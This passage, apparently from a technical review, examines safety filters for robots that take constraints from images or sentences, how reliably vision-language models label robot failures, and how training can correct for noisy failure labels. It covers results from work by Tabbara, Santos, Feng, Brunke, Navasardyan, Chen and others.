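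The same value function missed more unsafe states when the failure region was smaller. It missed 8 per cent when calibrated for a radius of 0.5 metres, 11 per cent for 0.4 metres and 15 per cent for 0.3 metres. The car's closest approach to the forbidden point averaged 0.57, 0.48 and 0.38 metres, respectively. These averages exceed the radii by 0.07 to 0.08 metres, slightly less than the 0.1 metres that *AnySafe* states.

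In a hardware test, a robot arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush. The projector learned from 300 recordings labelled with the objects' pixel positions. The arm then replayed 30 sweeps towards regions shown in constraint images. With the adaptable filter, the objects came too close to the forbidden region in under 2 per cent of states. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region, did worse, but the comparison favoured the adaptable filter because many constraint images didn't match any of the three regions. When the forbidden region lay between two of the trained ones, none of the fixed filters detected the danger.

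### What "similar" may include

An image doesn't specify which of its features the user objects to. A photograph of spilled candy also contains the arm, the bag and the lighting, and any of these could make another image similar to it. *AnySafe* fixes the relevant feature before run time by training its projector on scores that depend only on position. If a user objects to a knife in the middle of the table, nothing in this training teaches the projector to treat a sponge in the same place differently.

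Without the projector, the latent states measured position poorly, and the filter classed almost half of the unsafe states as safe. But the value function needs the information that the projector discards. A car's heading doesn't affect whether it is in the forbidden place, but it determines whether the car can still turn away. When the value function received only projected vectors, the share of safe starts that the filter kept safe fell from 92 to 50 per cent.

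A projector also can't restore anything the encoder has dropped. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* reports a severe case, using pairs of maze scenes that differ only in the block's position. In the unchanged world model, the median distance between the two latent states in a pair was about 0.001 per cent of the distance between scenes from different pairs. If a user photographed the ball beside the block as a failure, a projector built on that world model would treat the photograph as practically identical to one with the ball in the same position but without the block beside it. The maze tests used a classifier, not an image constraint, but both would receive the same latent state.

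The method also needs position labels for many images, which are available for chocolates on a table but not for most spills. The constraint image must come from the world model's training recordings or closely resemble them, so it cannot literally be "any image".

### From a sentence to a region on the map

A sentence about a mat or a strip of caution tape refers to a place, so software can translate it into a region. Santos and colleagues use OWLv2, a model that finds objects from a written description, to draw boxes around the matching objects in a camera image. The system uses depth readings to project the boxes onto the floor and adds the resulting area to the failure set. The robot has only three state variables, like the simulated car, so a grid solver can recompute V. The solver starts from the previous V instead of from the margin, which reduces computation. An update took 3 seconds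 in one simulated test.

This shortcut is exact as long as the failure set only grows, because the old values are then never too low and the backup brings them down to the right level. If the user withdraws a rule, the old values may be too low, and the undiscounted backup can leave them there, like the false solution for the bag at rest in the first section. The update rule used by Santos and colleagues only adds areas, which avoids this problem but also keeps any false detection in the failure set.

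The system was tested in two simulated homes and on a real robot near caution tape. A robot that relied on its geometric map drove through the forbidden area each time. A planner that knew about the area but had no safety filter also failed each time, either by colliding with something or entering the area. Only the filter with the translated sentence kept the robot away from the walls and out of the forbidden area. On the real robot, the filter controlled the motors 29 per cent of the time, and the trip took 26 seconds instead of 18. These are single outcomes for each method and scene, so they don't give failure rates.

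The wording of the instruction changed the failure set. When the user said "floormat and weights", the inferred region had 0.83 times the true area. When the user said "exercise station", it had 4.04 times the true area and covered most of the room. For the rug, every wording gave roughly the right area.

An instruction can also come too late, because the robot may already be inside the unsafe set that the new failure set creates. When the user mentioned the mat only after 12 seconds, the robot could no longer avoid it completely, and the fallback could only move the robot off it as quickly as possible.

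Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, extend the translation to speed limits. The language model GPT-4o fills in a template with the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance and limits on speed and turning. For "be extra careful near stairs", it has to choose the numbers itself. Leaving out the turning limit, the margin for such a rule is

ℓ = max{distance to the stairs, speed limit − speed} − buffer

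The robot satisfies the rule if it is far enough away or slow enough. But the formula compares metres with metres per second and subtracts the same buffer from both, so a buffer of 0.25 metres also requires a robot beside the stairs to drive 0.25 metres per second below the limit.

The system doesn't compute V for all states. At each step it samples 50 sequences of commands from the current state, predicts where each leads, records the lowest margin along the way and keeps the best sequence. It then repeats the search around that sequence. A short prediction is enough for a wheeled robot because it can brake to a halt, whereas stopping would not save a bag of candy that has already tipped. Even for the wheeled robot, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a short prediction gives no formal guarantee of continued safety.

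The tests covered 22 instructions in simulated homes and gardens, with five runs each. Depending on the type of instruction, the robot obeyed it in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 80 per cent with a filter that used only the geometry. The robot reached its goal in 92 per cent of runs with instructions such as "avoid going beneath the table", but in only 60 per cent with vague ones. The path planner also received the forbidden regions, so these results are not due to the filter alone. The simulated sensors had no noise.

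The same tests show that a forbidden region that is too large can keep the robot from finishing in time. Feng and colleagues trace each object's outline, whereas Santos and colleagues project a whole box. On instructions such as "avoid the swimming pool", the robot ran out of time in 45 per cent of runs with boxes, because the forbidden region blocked its way, compared with 5 per cent with outlines.

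*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to generate safety rules, so no one has to state them. The model receives the names of the object in the robot's hand and the objects around it, and lists unsafe arrangements. If it lists passing a cup of water above a laptop, the system extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and treats the result as a forbidden region. The system can also make the arm move slowly near an object or keep the cup upright.

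Brunke and colleagues checked the inferred rules against a list of more than 50 correct ones. When the model had to name all the rules at once, only 29 per cent of its rules were correct, and it found 78 per cent of those on the list. When it was asked separate questions instead, these figures rose to 60 and 99 per cent, though two in five of its rules were still unnecessary. They adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so the results might be worse for unfamiliar objects.

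With the filter, the arm never entered a forbidden state in 40 remotely controlled runs. A filter that used only geometry let a cup of water stay above some books 65 per cent of the time. Both figures count violations of rules that the language model produced, so they measure how well the filter enforces those rules, not whether the rules are right. The region above a laptop is also only a stand-in for the real failure, which is water on the laptop, so the filter forbids holding even a level cup there, though this does no harm.

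How cautious a filter is around a known obstacle can also depend on what the obstacle is. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses a vision-language model to make this adjustment. With the same obstacle geometry, the robot kept 0.405 metres farther from a person than from a harmless object. The model takes 0.158 seconds to respond, about nine times as long as a control step, so it runs alongside the controller to avoid delaying it.

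### One value function for many sentences

A sentence like "don't spill the candy" doesn't specify a region or a speed, and adding it to the robot's task instruction may not help. Tabbara and colleagues told π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, not to hit or grasp any object. It still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. They therefore trained a separate safety value function that takes such a sentence as an input.

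The filter reuses π0.5's encoder, which processes two camera images, the sentence and the arm's own sensor readings together. The encoder produces 968 vectors, and their average is the state z. A network called the critic then estimates Q(z, a), the worst margin to expect if the robot takes action a and follows the fallback policy afterwards. If the proposed action scores too low, the filter samples alternatives and, among those that score high enough, picks the one closest to the proposal.

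In the simulated task Safe Grab, an arm moves a block to a goal region. In Safe Wipe, it wipes dirt off a table. A milk box, a wine bottle and a black book stand nearby, and a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle" names one or two of them. The margin is

ℓ = distance to the nearest named object − 2 centimetres

where the distance is measured from the whole arm and anything it holds. The simulator supplied this distance. No vision-language model labelled the training states, because the eleven that Tabbara and colleagues tested as judges were not reliable enough. The sentence only selects which of three known distances counts. The experiments therefore test whether a value function can follow a sentence, and they leave open whether a model can work out from a sentence what a failure looks like. For a spill, someone would still have to provide the labels.

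The table gives results for 50 scenes per task. The filter with the true state receives exact object positions and a code for the named objects instead of images and a sentence. Task success in Safe Wipe is the share of dirt removed.

| Task | Filter | Collisions with named objects | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab | None | 76% | 100% |
| Safe Grab | True state | 46% | 60% |
| Safe Grab | Images and sentence | 46% | 40% |
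| Safe Grab | Images, one filter per object | 56% | 54% |
| Safe Wipe | None | 84% | 62% |
| Safe Wipe | True state | 48% | 9% |
| Safe Wipe | Images and sentence | 72% | 6% |
| Safe Wipe | Images, one filter per object | 58% | 6% |

In Safe Grab, the filter with images and a sentence prevented a substantial share of the collisions. The filter with exact positions collided just as often, so language and vision alone don't explain the remaining 46 per cent. Learning the value function was evidently difficult in itself. In Safe Wipe, collisions fell from 84 to 72 per cent, but this difference of six scenes out of 50 could be chance, and the arm removed a tenth as much dirt as before. Exact positions lowered collisions to 48 per cent, so perception matters more in this task.

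Videos of the failures suggest some causes. When the arm and an obstacle overlap in the camera image, the filter can't determine whether they touch, because it has no depth measurement. When two named objects stand close together, the fallback may avoid one and hit the other.

The filter in these tests was also too slow for a real robot. Choosing the closest safe action took about 220 milliseconds, but the controller needed a command every 50 milliseconds, so the simulator paused until the filter finished. Using the fallback action directly took 43 milliseconds and gave similar collision rates.

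### Does the filter avoid only what the sentence names?

A filter could reduce collisions by keeping the arm away from everything. To test for this, Tabbara and colleagues set up scenes with two objects and named only one as the one to avoid. In some runs the controller drove the arm towards the named object, and in others towards the unnamed one. A perfect filter would prevent all contact with the named object and still let the arm reach the unnamed one every time. They then repeated the test with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, none of which had appeared in the filter's training.

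| Task | Objects | Touched when named | Touched when not named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab | Familiar | 26% | 74% | 48 points |
| Safe Grab | New | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| Safe Wipe | Familiar | 38% | 56% | 18 points |
| Safe Wipe | New | 56% | 70% | 14 points |

The difference between the two contact rates is the best measure of whether the sentence matters. It clearly matters with familiar objects in Safe Grab. With new objects, the difference shrank to 8 points, so the filter hardly distinguished the object it was supposed to avoid from the one it could touch. Tabbara and colleagues describe the results as partial transfer to unseen constraints, which is generous for this task. In Safe Wipe, the filter intervened less with new objects of either kind, and the difference was already small with familiar ones.

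Averaging the encoder's 968 vectors may discard details about where objects are. A version that learned to weight the vectors raised the difference in Safe Grab from 48 to 58 points but lowered it in Safe Wipe from 18 to 4. Its training data would also take up about 740 gigabytes, compared with 0.8 for the average.

A third task used sentences to specify what the robot should do. The arm had to stack coloured blocks on a base block in a given order, following instructions such as "grasp the red cube". The margin was positive only near the named block. The controller always reached for the nearest loose block, which was never the right one at the start. With the filter, the arm followed the order in 80 per cent of scenes with three blocks and 64 per cent with four.

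The figure for three blocks is weak evidence that the filter used the sentence. Only two of those blocks are loose, so if the nearer one is always wrong, a filter could get the order right every time by steering to the farther one and ignoring the sentence. That shortcut isn't enough with four blocks, so the 64 per cent is more informative. That figure fell to 44 per cent when two of the blocks had new colours.

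Tabbara and colleagues also replaced the two loose blocks in the smaller task with cylinders in new colours. The arm followed the instruction in 72 per cent of scenes when the sentence contained the correct word, "cylinder", and in 64 per cent when it contained "cube" instead, with the colour still correct. They conclude that the filter can rely on colour when the shape doesn't match. Relying on colour could explain both figures, which are too close together to show that the wrong word made a difference.

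They point out that the right response to such a sentence depends on the user, who may want the robot to refuse or to take the closest match. Their critic returns a value either way and cannot request clarification. Feng and colleagues use GPT-4o to translate instructions into rules. In 60 attempts, it produced the correct rule 52 times and a request for clarification the other eight times.

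## How reliably do vision-language models recognise robot failures?

Someone has to label images before a filter can learn to avoid a spill. A VLM could do this labelling because, given an image and a sentence, it can answer "failure" or "no failure" without any training on the task.

Researchers have tested whether vision-language models can tell if a single image shows a failure, if a finished attempt succeeded, and if a failure is about to happen. A margin function relies on the single-image judgements, because its sign must show whether each state is in the failure set. The safety value function V accounts for future failures. Most published tests concern finished attempts.

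### Single images

Tabbara and colleagues ran the most direct test in August 2026. They had the π0.5 policy carry out simulated tabletop tasks, such as placing a can of soup on a plate, with a milk carton, a wine bottle and a black book nearby. They did not instruct the policy to avoid these objects, and 88.6 per cent of its 5,000 runs contained at least one violation. They drew 250 failed and 250 safe moments from the runs and took the correct labels from the simulator's log. A moment counted as failed if a forbidden object had toppled or was touching the arm or anything the arm held or pushed.

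Eleven VLMs received an external image and a wrist-camera image side by side, along with the constraint, a list of what counts as a failure, and an example.

| Model | Failures caught | Safe states passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
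| Five other models | 0–9.2% | 98–100% |

Ten of the eleven models erred mainly by missing failures, which can give a doomed state a positive value. Even the best of these ten missed 44 per cent of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B erred mainly by labelling safe states as failures. It had a high catch rate partly because it answered "failure" for three quarters of all the images. Random answers at that rate would have caught 75 per cent of the failures and passed 25 per cent of the safe states.

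Half of the test images showed a failure, which is far more than in most robot recordings. Under the assumptions used earlier, about 6 per cent of the candy images would show one. If the best model had the same error rates on those images, then out of every 1,000 it would correctly flag 34 of the 60 failures and wrongly flag 45 of the 940 safe images. More than half of its failure labels would be false alarms, even though it would correctly label 95 per cent of the safe images.

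Some of the false alarms in the test may have been reasonable answers. The prompt's definition of failure included an object that the robot had pushed aside, even after the arm had moved away, whereas the log recorded only contact and toppling. This mismatch can't explain the missed failures, because the prompt listed contact and toppling too.

Poor perception probably explains some of the models' mistakes. Tabbara and colleagues asked models which object the gripper was holding and which was closest to it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 answered the first question correctly in 74 per cent of cases and the second in 73 per cent. No other model exceeded 53 per cent on either question. A model that can't identify the object nearest to the gripper is unlikely to detect whether the two are touching.

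### Pairs of images and short clips

The same work also tested two other kinds of question. In the first, a model saw two images and had to choose the safer one. Half of the 500 pairs showed a failure and a safe state. The rest showed either two safe states, where the safer one had more clearance from the forbidden object, or two failures, where the safer one was less severe. A toppled bottle counted as worse than a touched one. GPT-5.5 chose correctly in 65.2 per cent of pairs and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in 57.8 per cent. Six models scored between 50.0 and 50.4 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

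Comparing two images doesn't establish whether either shows a failure, so a wrong choice can't be counted as a missed failure or a false alarm. Even perfect answers wouldn't determine where the margin is zero. Wrong answers also shrink the fitted differences in margin between states. If 35 per cent of the comparisons between two kinds of state are wrong, the Bradley–Terry model fits a cost difference of only about 0.6.

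In the other variant, the models saw ten consecutive frames, or about one second of video, and had to report whether any frame contained a violation. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 caught only 37.6 per cent of the failed clips, and GPT-5.5 caught 36.0 per cent. Both still passed more than 90 per cent of the safe clips, so the errors were again mostly missed failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 5.8 per cent, down from 85.6 per cent with single images, so its apparent caution depended on how the question was put.

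The clips were a different sample from the single images, and a clip counted as failed if it had contact in even one frame, so the drop doesn't prove that extra frames make recognition worse. Nor does it support the idea that video solves the problem. Even a correct answer for a clip wouldn't identify which frame to label as the failure.

### Finished attempts

There is much more evidence on how well VLMs judge whether a robot completed its task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collects 2,197 recorded attempts, 1,176 of them failures, from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, and most of the others were staged or made by altering a successful recording. In September 2026, the paper reported scores for 13 VLM detectors, which had to decide from the instruction and the recording whether the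 attempt had succeeded.

The 13 detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, on which a detector that always gives the same answer scores 0.50, whatever the mix of failures and successes. RoboFAC-7B scored 0.53 on 60 attempts from its own developers' collection, because it recognised all 30 failures but only 2 of the 30 successes. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6 per cent, but answering "failure" every time would have scored 79.7 per cent on the set they used, because that was the proportion of failures in it.

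The best detector was Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77 over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. The open model Gemma-4-31B-it scored 0.75, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.69. Scores varied widely between sources. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one and 0.60 on two others, so a score on one source is a poor guide to the score on another. Navasardyan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o reached 0.89 on one collection of robot recordings, 0.20 above its mean here.

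Error rates in real use may be slightly higher, because Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced every attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. A detector working in a kitchen would also have to judge ambiguous attempts.

A failed attempt also isn't necessarily harmful. In one source, 61 of the 67 failures are timeouts, and a robot that runs out of time may have damaged nothing. Conversely, an arm can knock over a bottle and still put the can on the plate. These scores are therefore more informative about the target margin r in a reach-avoid problem than about the safety margin ℓ. For r, a false "success" acts like a missed failure.

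### Detectors trained on failures

Five of the 13 detectors were VLMs that their developers had fine-tuned on examples of robot failures. All five scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. To rule out differences in the base models (the VLMs before this fine-tuning) as the reason for the low scores, Navasardyan and colleagues also tested each detector's base model with the same prompt and images.

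| Specialised detector | Balanced accuracy | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

None of the five models beat its base model, although Guardian and FailSense nearly tied with theirs. Guardian did well on two sources from its own developers, scoring 0.74 and 0.85, close to its published results. Without those two sources, its mean fell to 0.60, compared with 0.64 for its base model.

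A detector trained on failures from one source can learn to recognise how that source produced them. Guardian created many of its failure examples by altering successful recordings so that the arm handled the wrong object or left it in the wrong place. A detector can learn to recognise traces of these edits, which are absent when a real gripper slips.

In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) created failure examples from simulated demonstrations in which the robot had followed its instruction. They paired a recording with a different instruction of the same type, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot that lifts the red one. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM on these pairs and added three small classifiers that read its inner layers and vote together with the VLM's own answer. The resulting system, FailSense, reached 90 per cent accuracy on data of this kind,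 and 74 per cent on real recordings after some further training of the small classifiers.

No robot in the detector's training recordings dropped or missed anything. Grislain and colleagues reported that the detector still generalised to simulated grasping and rotation errors, where it beat a model trained on those errors by 19 points. But a year later, it scored no better than chance across the benchmark's sources. It is also trained to detect the wrong thing for a safety filter, since lifting the red block instead of the blue one harms nothing.

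The specialised detectors erred in different ways. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B answered "failure" for almost everything, so a filter that used them would raise many false alarms. In a source containing only failures, FailSense-Calvin-3B recognised 73 per cent of the attempts as failures and RoboReward-8B recognised none.

### A lean towards success

That source consists of 30 scripted kitchen episodes with a real robot arm, and it is the only one whose scores isolate missed failures. Gemini 3 Flash, the best detector overall, recognised 12 of the 30 failures, GPT-4o recognised 16 and Gemma-4-31B-it recognised 22. All three missed at least a quarter. In a second run with settings that reduce randomness, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 17 of the same 30, so small differences on this source mean little.

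To find out why, Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B-it wrote before its answers. The model often described the doubtful point correctly but still answered "success". For a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer. In another case, the gripper dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In a third, grapes appeared to be between the gripper's fingers from one camera, and the model accepted that view even though two others showed the grapes still on the table.

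These examples all point to missed failures, but they come from an informal reading of a small share of the errors, mostly from one model. Navasardyan and colleagues say that nothing in this part is statistically supported. The single-image test is better evidence of the same tendency because it covers eleven models and reports the two kinds of error separately.

Gemma-4-31B-it's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. The paper concludes that too little reasoning doesn't account for the errors, and the abstract adds that more reasoning effort doesn't remove the bias. These averages support only the first claim. Hard cases probably produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so only an experiment that varied reasoning effort on the same attempts could show whether more effort helps.

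### Contact in a few dozen pixels

The lowest scores came from a source in which people steered an arm through assembly tasks, such as inserting and twisting parts on a board. None of the 13 detectors scored above 0.60 there, and their average was 0.52. In later runs with different settings, Gemma-4-31B-it scored 0.61, and 0.65 when everything outside the relevant area was blacked out.

In Navasardyan and colleagues' results, accuracy seemed to depend on what evidence a viewer needs to recognise the failure. They found no sign that it depended on the type of robot or task. The detectors mostly caught failures that can be recognised from the object's identity, such as picking up the wrong object. They mostly missed grippers that had closed on nothing, grasps that slipped and objects released slightly off target. Judging whether a peg is fully inserted may depend on a few dozen pixels in an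 image of the whole workspace, and the camera may also be on the wrong side of the peg.

This suggests that a VLM's usefulness as a labeller depends on the type of harm. Candy on a table and a block lying flat change the scene visibly and permanently, while an arm brushing a bottle changes very little, and only for a moment. Tabbara and colleagues counted touched and toppled objects together, so the best model's 56 per cent may combine a higher rate for toppling with a lower one for contact. The model mentioned earlier, which judged a cube in a drawer far more reliably than an open window, fits the same pattern.

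If the decisive area is small, cropping the image to that area should help. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and had it draw a rectangle around the region that would show whether the robot had failed. They cropped the recordings from fixed cameras to this rectangle and ran the detector as before. Its mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, a gain of 2.3 points before rounding. Cropping corrected 223 answers and made 160 correct ones wrong.

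Cropping gained 10.7 points on one simulated source, where the workspace is wide and the objects are small, but 2.3 points on the assembly tasks. On the kitchen episodes, the number of recognised failures fell from 17 to 15, so there is no sign that cropping reduces missed failures in particular. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing distractions. In a separate test with Gemma-4-31B-it as the detector, blacking out the surroundings worked almost as well as cropping (0.784 against 0.787), and enlarging the cropped image to full size did worse (0.774).

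Combining detectors helped about as little. A majority vote of the three strongest scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. On the assembly tasks, the vote scored only 0.55. The detectors mostly misjudged different attempts. In an average pair of the 13, both detectors misjudged only 28 per cent of the attempts that at least one misjudged. But the errors of the three strongest aren't independent. If they were, the vote would have scored about 0.83.

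### Newer models in October 2026

Neither of these tests included the models OpenAI and Anthropic released in the autumn of 2026. In October, Chen (2026, *RoboJev*) tested four of them on finished attempts, along with his own judge, RoboJev-27B, and the model he had trained it from. The table gives balanced accuracy on 268 attempts by a low-cost arm, the SO-101, and on 459 attempts from eight other combinations of laboratory, robot and camera.

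| Model | Frames from main camera | SO-101 arm | Other labs and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| Base model of RoboJev | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| RoboJev-27B | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |

RoboJev had trained on other recordings of the SO-101 arm, which could explain its lead there. The four general-purpose models also scored 14 to 18 points lower in the last column, which RoboJev's training can't explain, so those attempts must be harder to judge, at least from four frames.

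Both sets overlap with sources in the September benchmark, so a rough comparison over time is possible. On recordings from the same SO-101 collection, the best detector in September scored 0.78, well below the newer models' 92 to 93 per cent. But Navasardyan and colleagues used only attempts by the most successful policy, and weaker policies' failures may be easier to see. On the source related to the last column, Gemini 3 Flash had scored 0.83, higher than any of the newer models. However, it saw more of each recording, and Navasardyan and colleagues had removed partly completed attempts and one robot with a moving camera. Newer models may well be better judges, but these figures don't show by how much.

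The comparison of RoboJev with its base model is cleaner, because both received identical images and text. Further training raised balanced accuracy by 7 points on the SO-101 arm and lowered it by about 1 point elsewhere, the same pattern as with Guardian. Chen penalised the model for moving away from the base model's answers on some of the data. A version without the penalty ranked the attempts from other laboratories less accurately, with an AUC of 0.85 instead of 0.89.

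Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether missed failures or false alarms are more common. On the attempts from other laboratories, RoboJev often assigned a lower probability of success than the true rate, which suggests that it leaned towards false alarms, unlike the general-purpose models in September. Its probabilities for those attempts differed from the observed rates by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 on the SO-101 arm. A threshold chosen on one robot may therefore be wrong for another.

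When Chen gave RoboJev only the last frame from each camera, its AUC on the attempts from other laboratories fell from 0.89 to 0.78. Some outcomes can't be judged from a single moment, but a margin function that takes only one moment as input still has to assign them a sign. Chen also had one person label 200 videos from public collections, who found the outcome unclear in 65 of them. The four general-purpose models and RoboJev judged 93 to 94 per cent of the other 135 correctly.

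Chen warns that neither a low average error nor high confidence makes such a detector a safety monitor. One reason is that a few frames spread over a whole attempt can miss a brief contact or spill.

### Warnings before a failure

A monitor that recognises a failure only once it is visible cannot prevent it. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether VLMs can give useful early warnings. The study used recordings of three mobile robots: one in offices among people, one indoors among obstacles and one in outdoor crowds. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) classified 34,912 frames as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The models received between 2 and 32 recent images and, in some versions, data on the robot's motion and its distance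 from obstacles.

The correct labels came mostly from measured distances. A frame counted as unsafe if a person or obstacle was closer than a limit of 0.35 to 0.6 metres, depending on the robot. Only 4 per cent of the frames were unsafe. Across all 96 combinations of model, input and number of images, no model recognised more than 1.06 per cent of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. The highest overall accuracy was 73.4 per cent, and answering "safe" every time would have scored 71.6 per cent.

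This result shows almost no recognition of failures, but part of the miss may come from differing definitions of "unsafe". The prompt described it as contact, collision or extreme closeness and didn't mention the distance limits, so a model could reasonably call a person half a metre away "potentially unsafe". Farooq and colleagues also suggest that images are often blurred or blocked at the moment of contact.

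They therefore treated "potentially unsafe" as a warning and checked its timing before each of 86 unsafe events. A warning came too late if it left less time than the robot needed to react and brake, plus a safety margin. It was useful if it came within the five seconds before that cutoff, and too early if it came before then. The table shows three of the 24 combinations they examined this way.

| Model and input | No warning | Too late | Useful | Too early |
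|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 7 | 11 | 19 | 49 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 2 | 15 | 18 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 6 images and robot data | 8 | 12 | 15 | 51 |

With six images, InternVL gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, but it also misclassified 45.7 per cent of all frames. Only 28.4 per cent of the frames were anything other than safe, so at least 17.3 per cent must have been safe frames that it flagged, which is about a quarter of all safe frames. A model that raises so many false alarms will give a warning before most real events by chance. The best result in the study is the 19 useful warnings in the first row, which covered 22 per cent of events. Narrowing the useful period to one second cut them to 9.

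A warning that comes too late for the robot to stop is effectively a missed failure. If it comes too early, it acts like a false alarm, and a robot that responded to it would brake long before it had to. The right moment depends on the robot's speed and brakes, which a camera image doesn't show. Giving the models motion data, including an estimated stopping distance or time, didn't produce more useful warnings than the best image-only version. The models were small and hadn't been trained on the task, so larger or newer ones might do better.

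*ReAP* (2026) uses a detector for visible failures and a separate predictor that estimates the risk of the robot's next actions. In one example, a cloth slips out of the robot's right gripper during folding, and the predictor raises the alarm before the detector does. Unlike V, a warning that the current policy is about to fail doesn't show whether a different action could still keep the cloth in the gripper.

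## Can labelling errors be corrected or bounded?

A designer with an unreliable judge can repair its labels, allow for its errors in training, or make the finished filter more cautious. The best judge in the single-image test by Tabbara and colleagues makes a useful example. It caught 56.4 per cent of failures and wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of safe states. If it labels 1,000 images, of which 100 show a failure, the expected numbers are:

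| | Flagged as failed | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failed images | 56.4 | 43.6 |
| 900 safe images | 43.2 | 856.8 |

Only about 57 per cent of the flags are right, and 44 per cent of the failures have no flag.

### Changing the training loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* how to train on labels that contain errors so that the errors cancel out on average. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the image is really safe or failed.

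Let L_F be the classifier's loss on an image if the correct label is "failed", and L_S its loss if the correct label is "safe". The task is to find a new loss K_F for flagged images and K_S for unflagged ones. A real failure gets a flag with probability 0.564 and a safe state with probability 0.048, so the new losses must satisfy

0.564 K_F + 0.436 K_S = L_F

0.048 K_F + 0.952 K_S = L_S

Solving the two equations gives the corrected loss:

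K_F = (0.952 L_F − 0.436 L_S) / 0.516

K_S = (0.564 L_S − 0.048 L_F) / 0.516

The divisor is 1 − 0.436 − 0.048 = 0.516. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

K_F − K_S = (L_F − L_S) / 0.516 ≈ 1.94 (L_F − L_S)

Changing one label therefore moves the corrected loss 1.94 times as far as it moves the original loss. Random labelling errors cause 1.94 times as much variation in training, and averaging it out takes about 3.8 times as many labels. If the judge guesses at random, the divisor is zero and the loss cannot be corrected.

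*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected loss can also be negative. With the hinge loss and δ = 1, an output of −1 for a flagged image has a corrected loss of −1.69, and the loss falls without limit as the output becomes more negative. A network that can memorise single images could lower its loss this way, so its outputs need a bound during training. Natarajan and colleagues add that the corrected hinge loss is no longer convex, which makes the best solution harder to find. The corrected logistic loss remains convex.

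The second method keeps the original loss and changes the weights. A state that is equally likely to be safe or failed gets a flag 30.6 per cent of the time, halfway between the rates for safe states (4.8 per cent) and failed ones (56.4 per cent). The classifier should therefore call a state failed when more than 30.6 per cent of its labels are flags. Weighting flagged images by 0.694 and unflagged ones by 0.306 sets the cut-off at that level. Without the weights, the cut-off would be 50 per cent, and the classifier would call a state failed only if the true probability of failure exceeded 88 per cent.

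The class-averaged hinge loss that Nakamura and colleagues use already makes an adjustment of this kind. If a share η of the images at a latent state are real failures, the judge flags a share of 0.048 + 0.516η. Across the dataset it flags 0.048 + 0.516 × 0.1, or just under 10 per cent. The loss labels a state as failed when its share of flagged images is above the dataset's share, which happens exactly when η is above 10 per cent. Correct labels would give the same rule, so random errors don't move the ideal boundary for this loss, but they make it harder to find from limited data. In a group of 20 similar safe images, the judge will flag two or more about a quarter of the time, which is enough to make the whole group look failed. The cut-off of 30.6 per cent almost never makes that mistake, and it would miss only 1.6 per cent of groups of 20 failed images.

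In a test on artificial data, Natarajan and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the labels in both classes. Accuracy was still 88.5 per cent, compared with 90.8 per cent with correct labels. Results varied more across six standard datasets. With 30 per cent of one class and 10 per cent of the other flipped, the corrected loss reached 84 per cent accuracy on heart-disease data and the weighted loss 57 per cent. On a dataset of image features, the corrected loss reached 83 per cent and the weighted loss 89 per cent. All the flips were random, which is the method's main assumption.

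### When the errors cluster

Vision-language models are worse at recognising brief contacts than lasting changes to the scene, so their errors aren't random. In an extreme version of the example, 56.4 per cent of the failures are toppled objects, all of which the judge catches, and the other 43.6 per cent are contacts, all of which it misses. The overall error rates and the corrected loss are the same as before, but every image of a contact now has the label "safe". For these images the classifier's corrected loss is −0.19 if it outputs +1 and 2.19 if it outputs −1, so it learns to classify contacts as safe.

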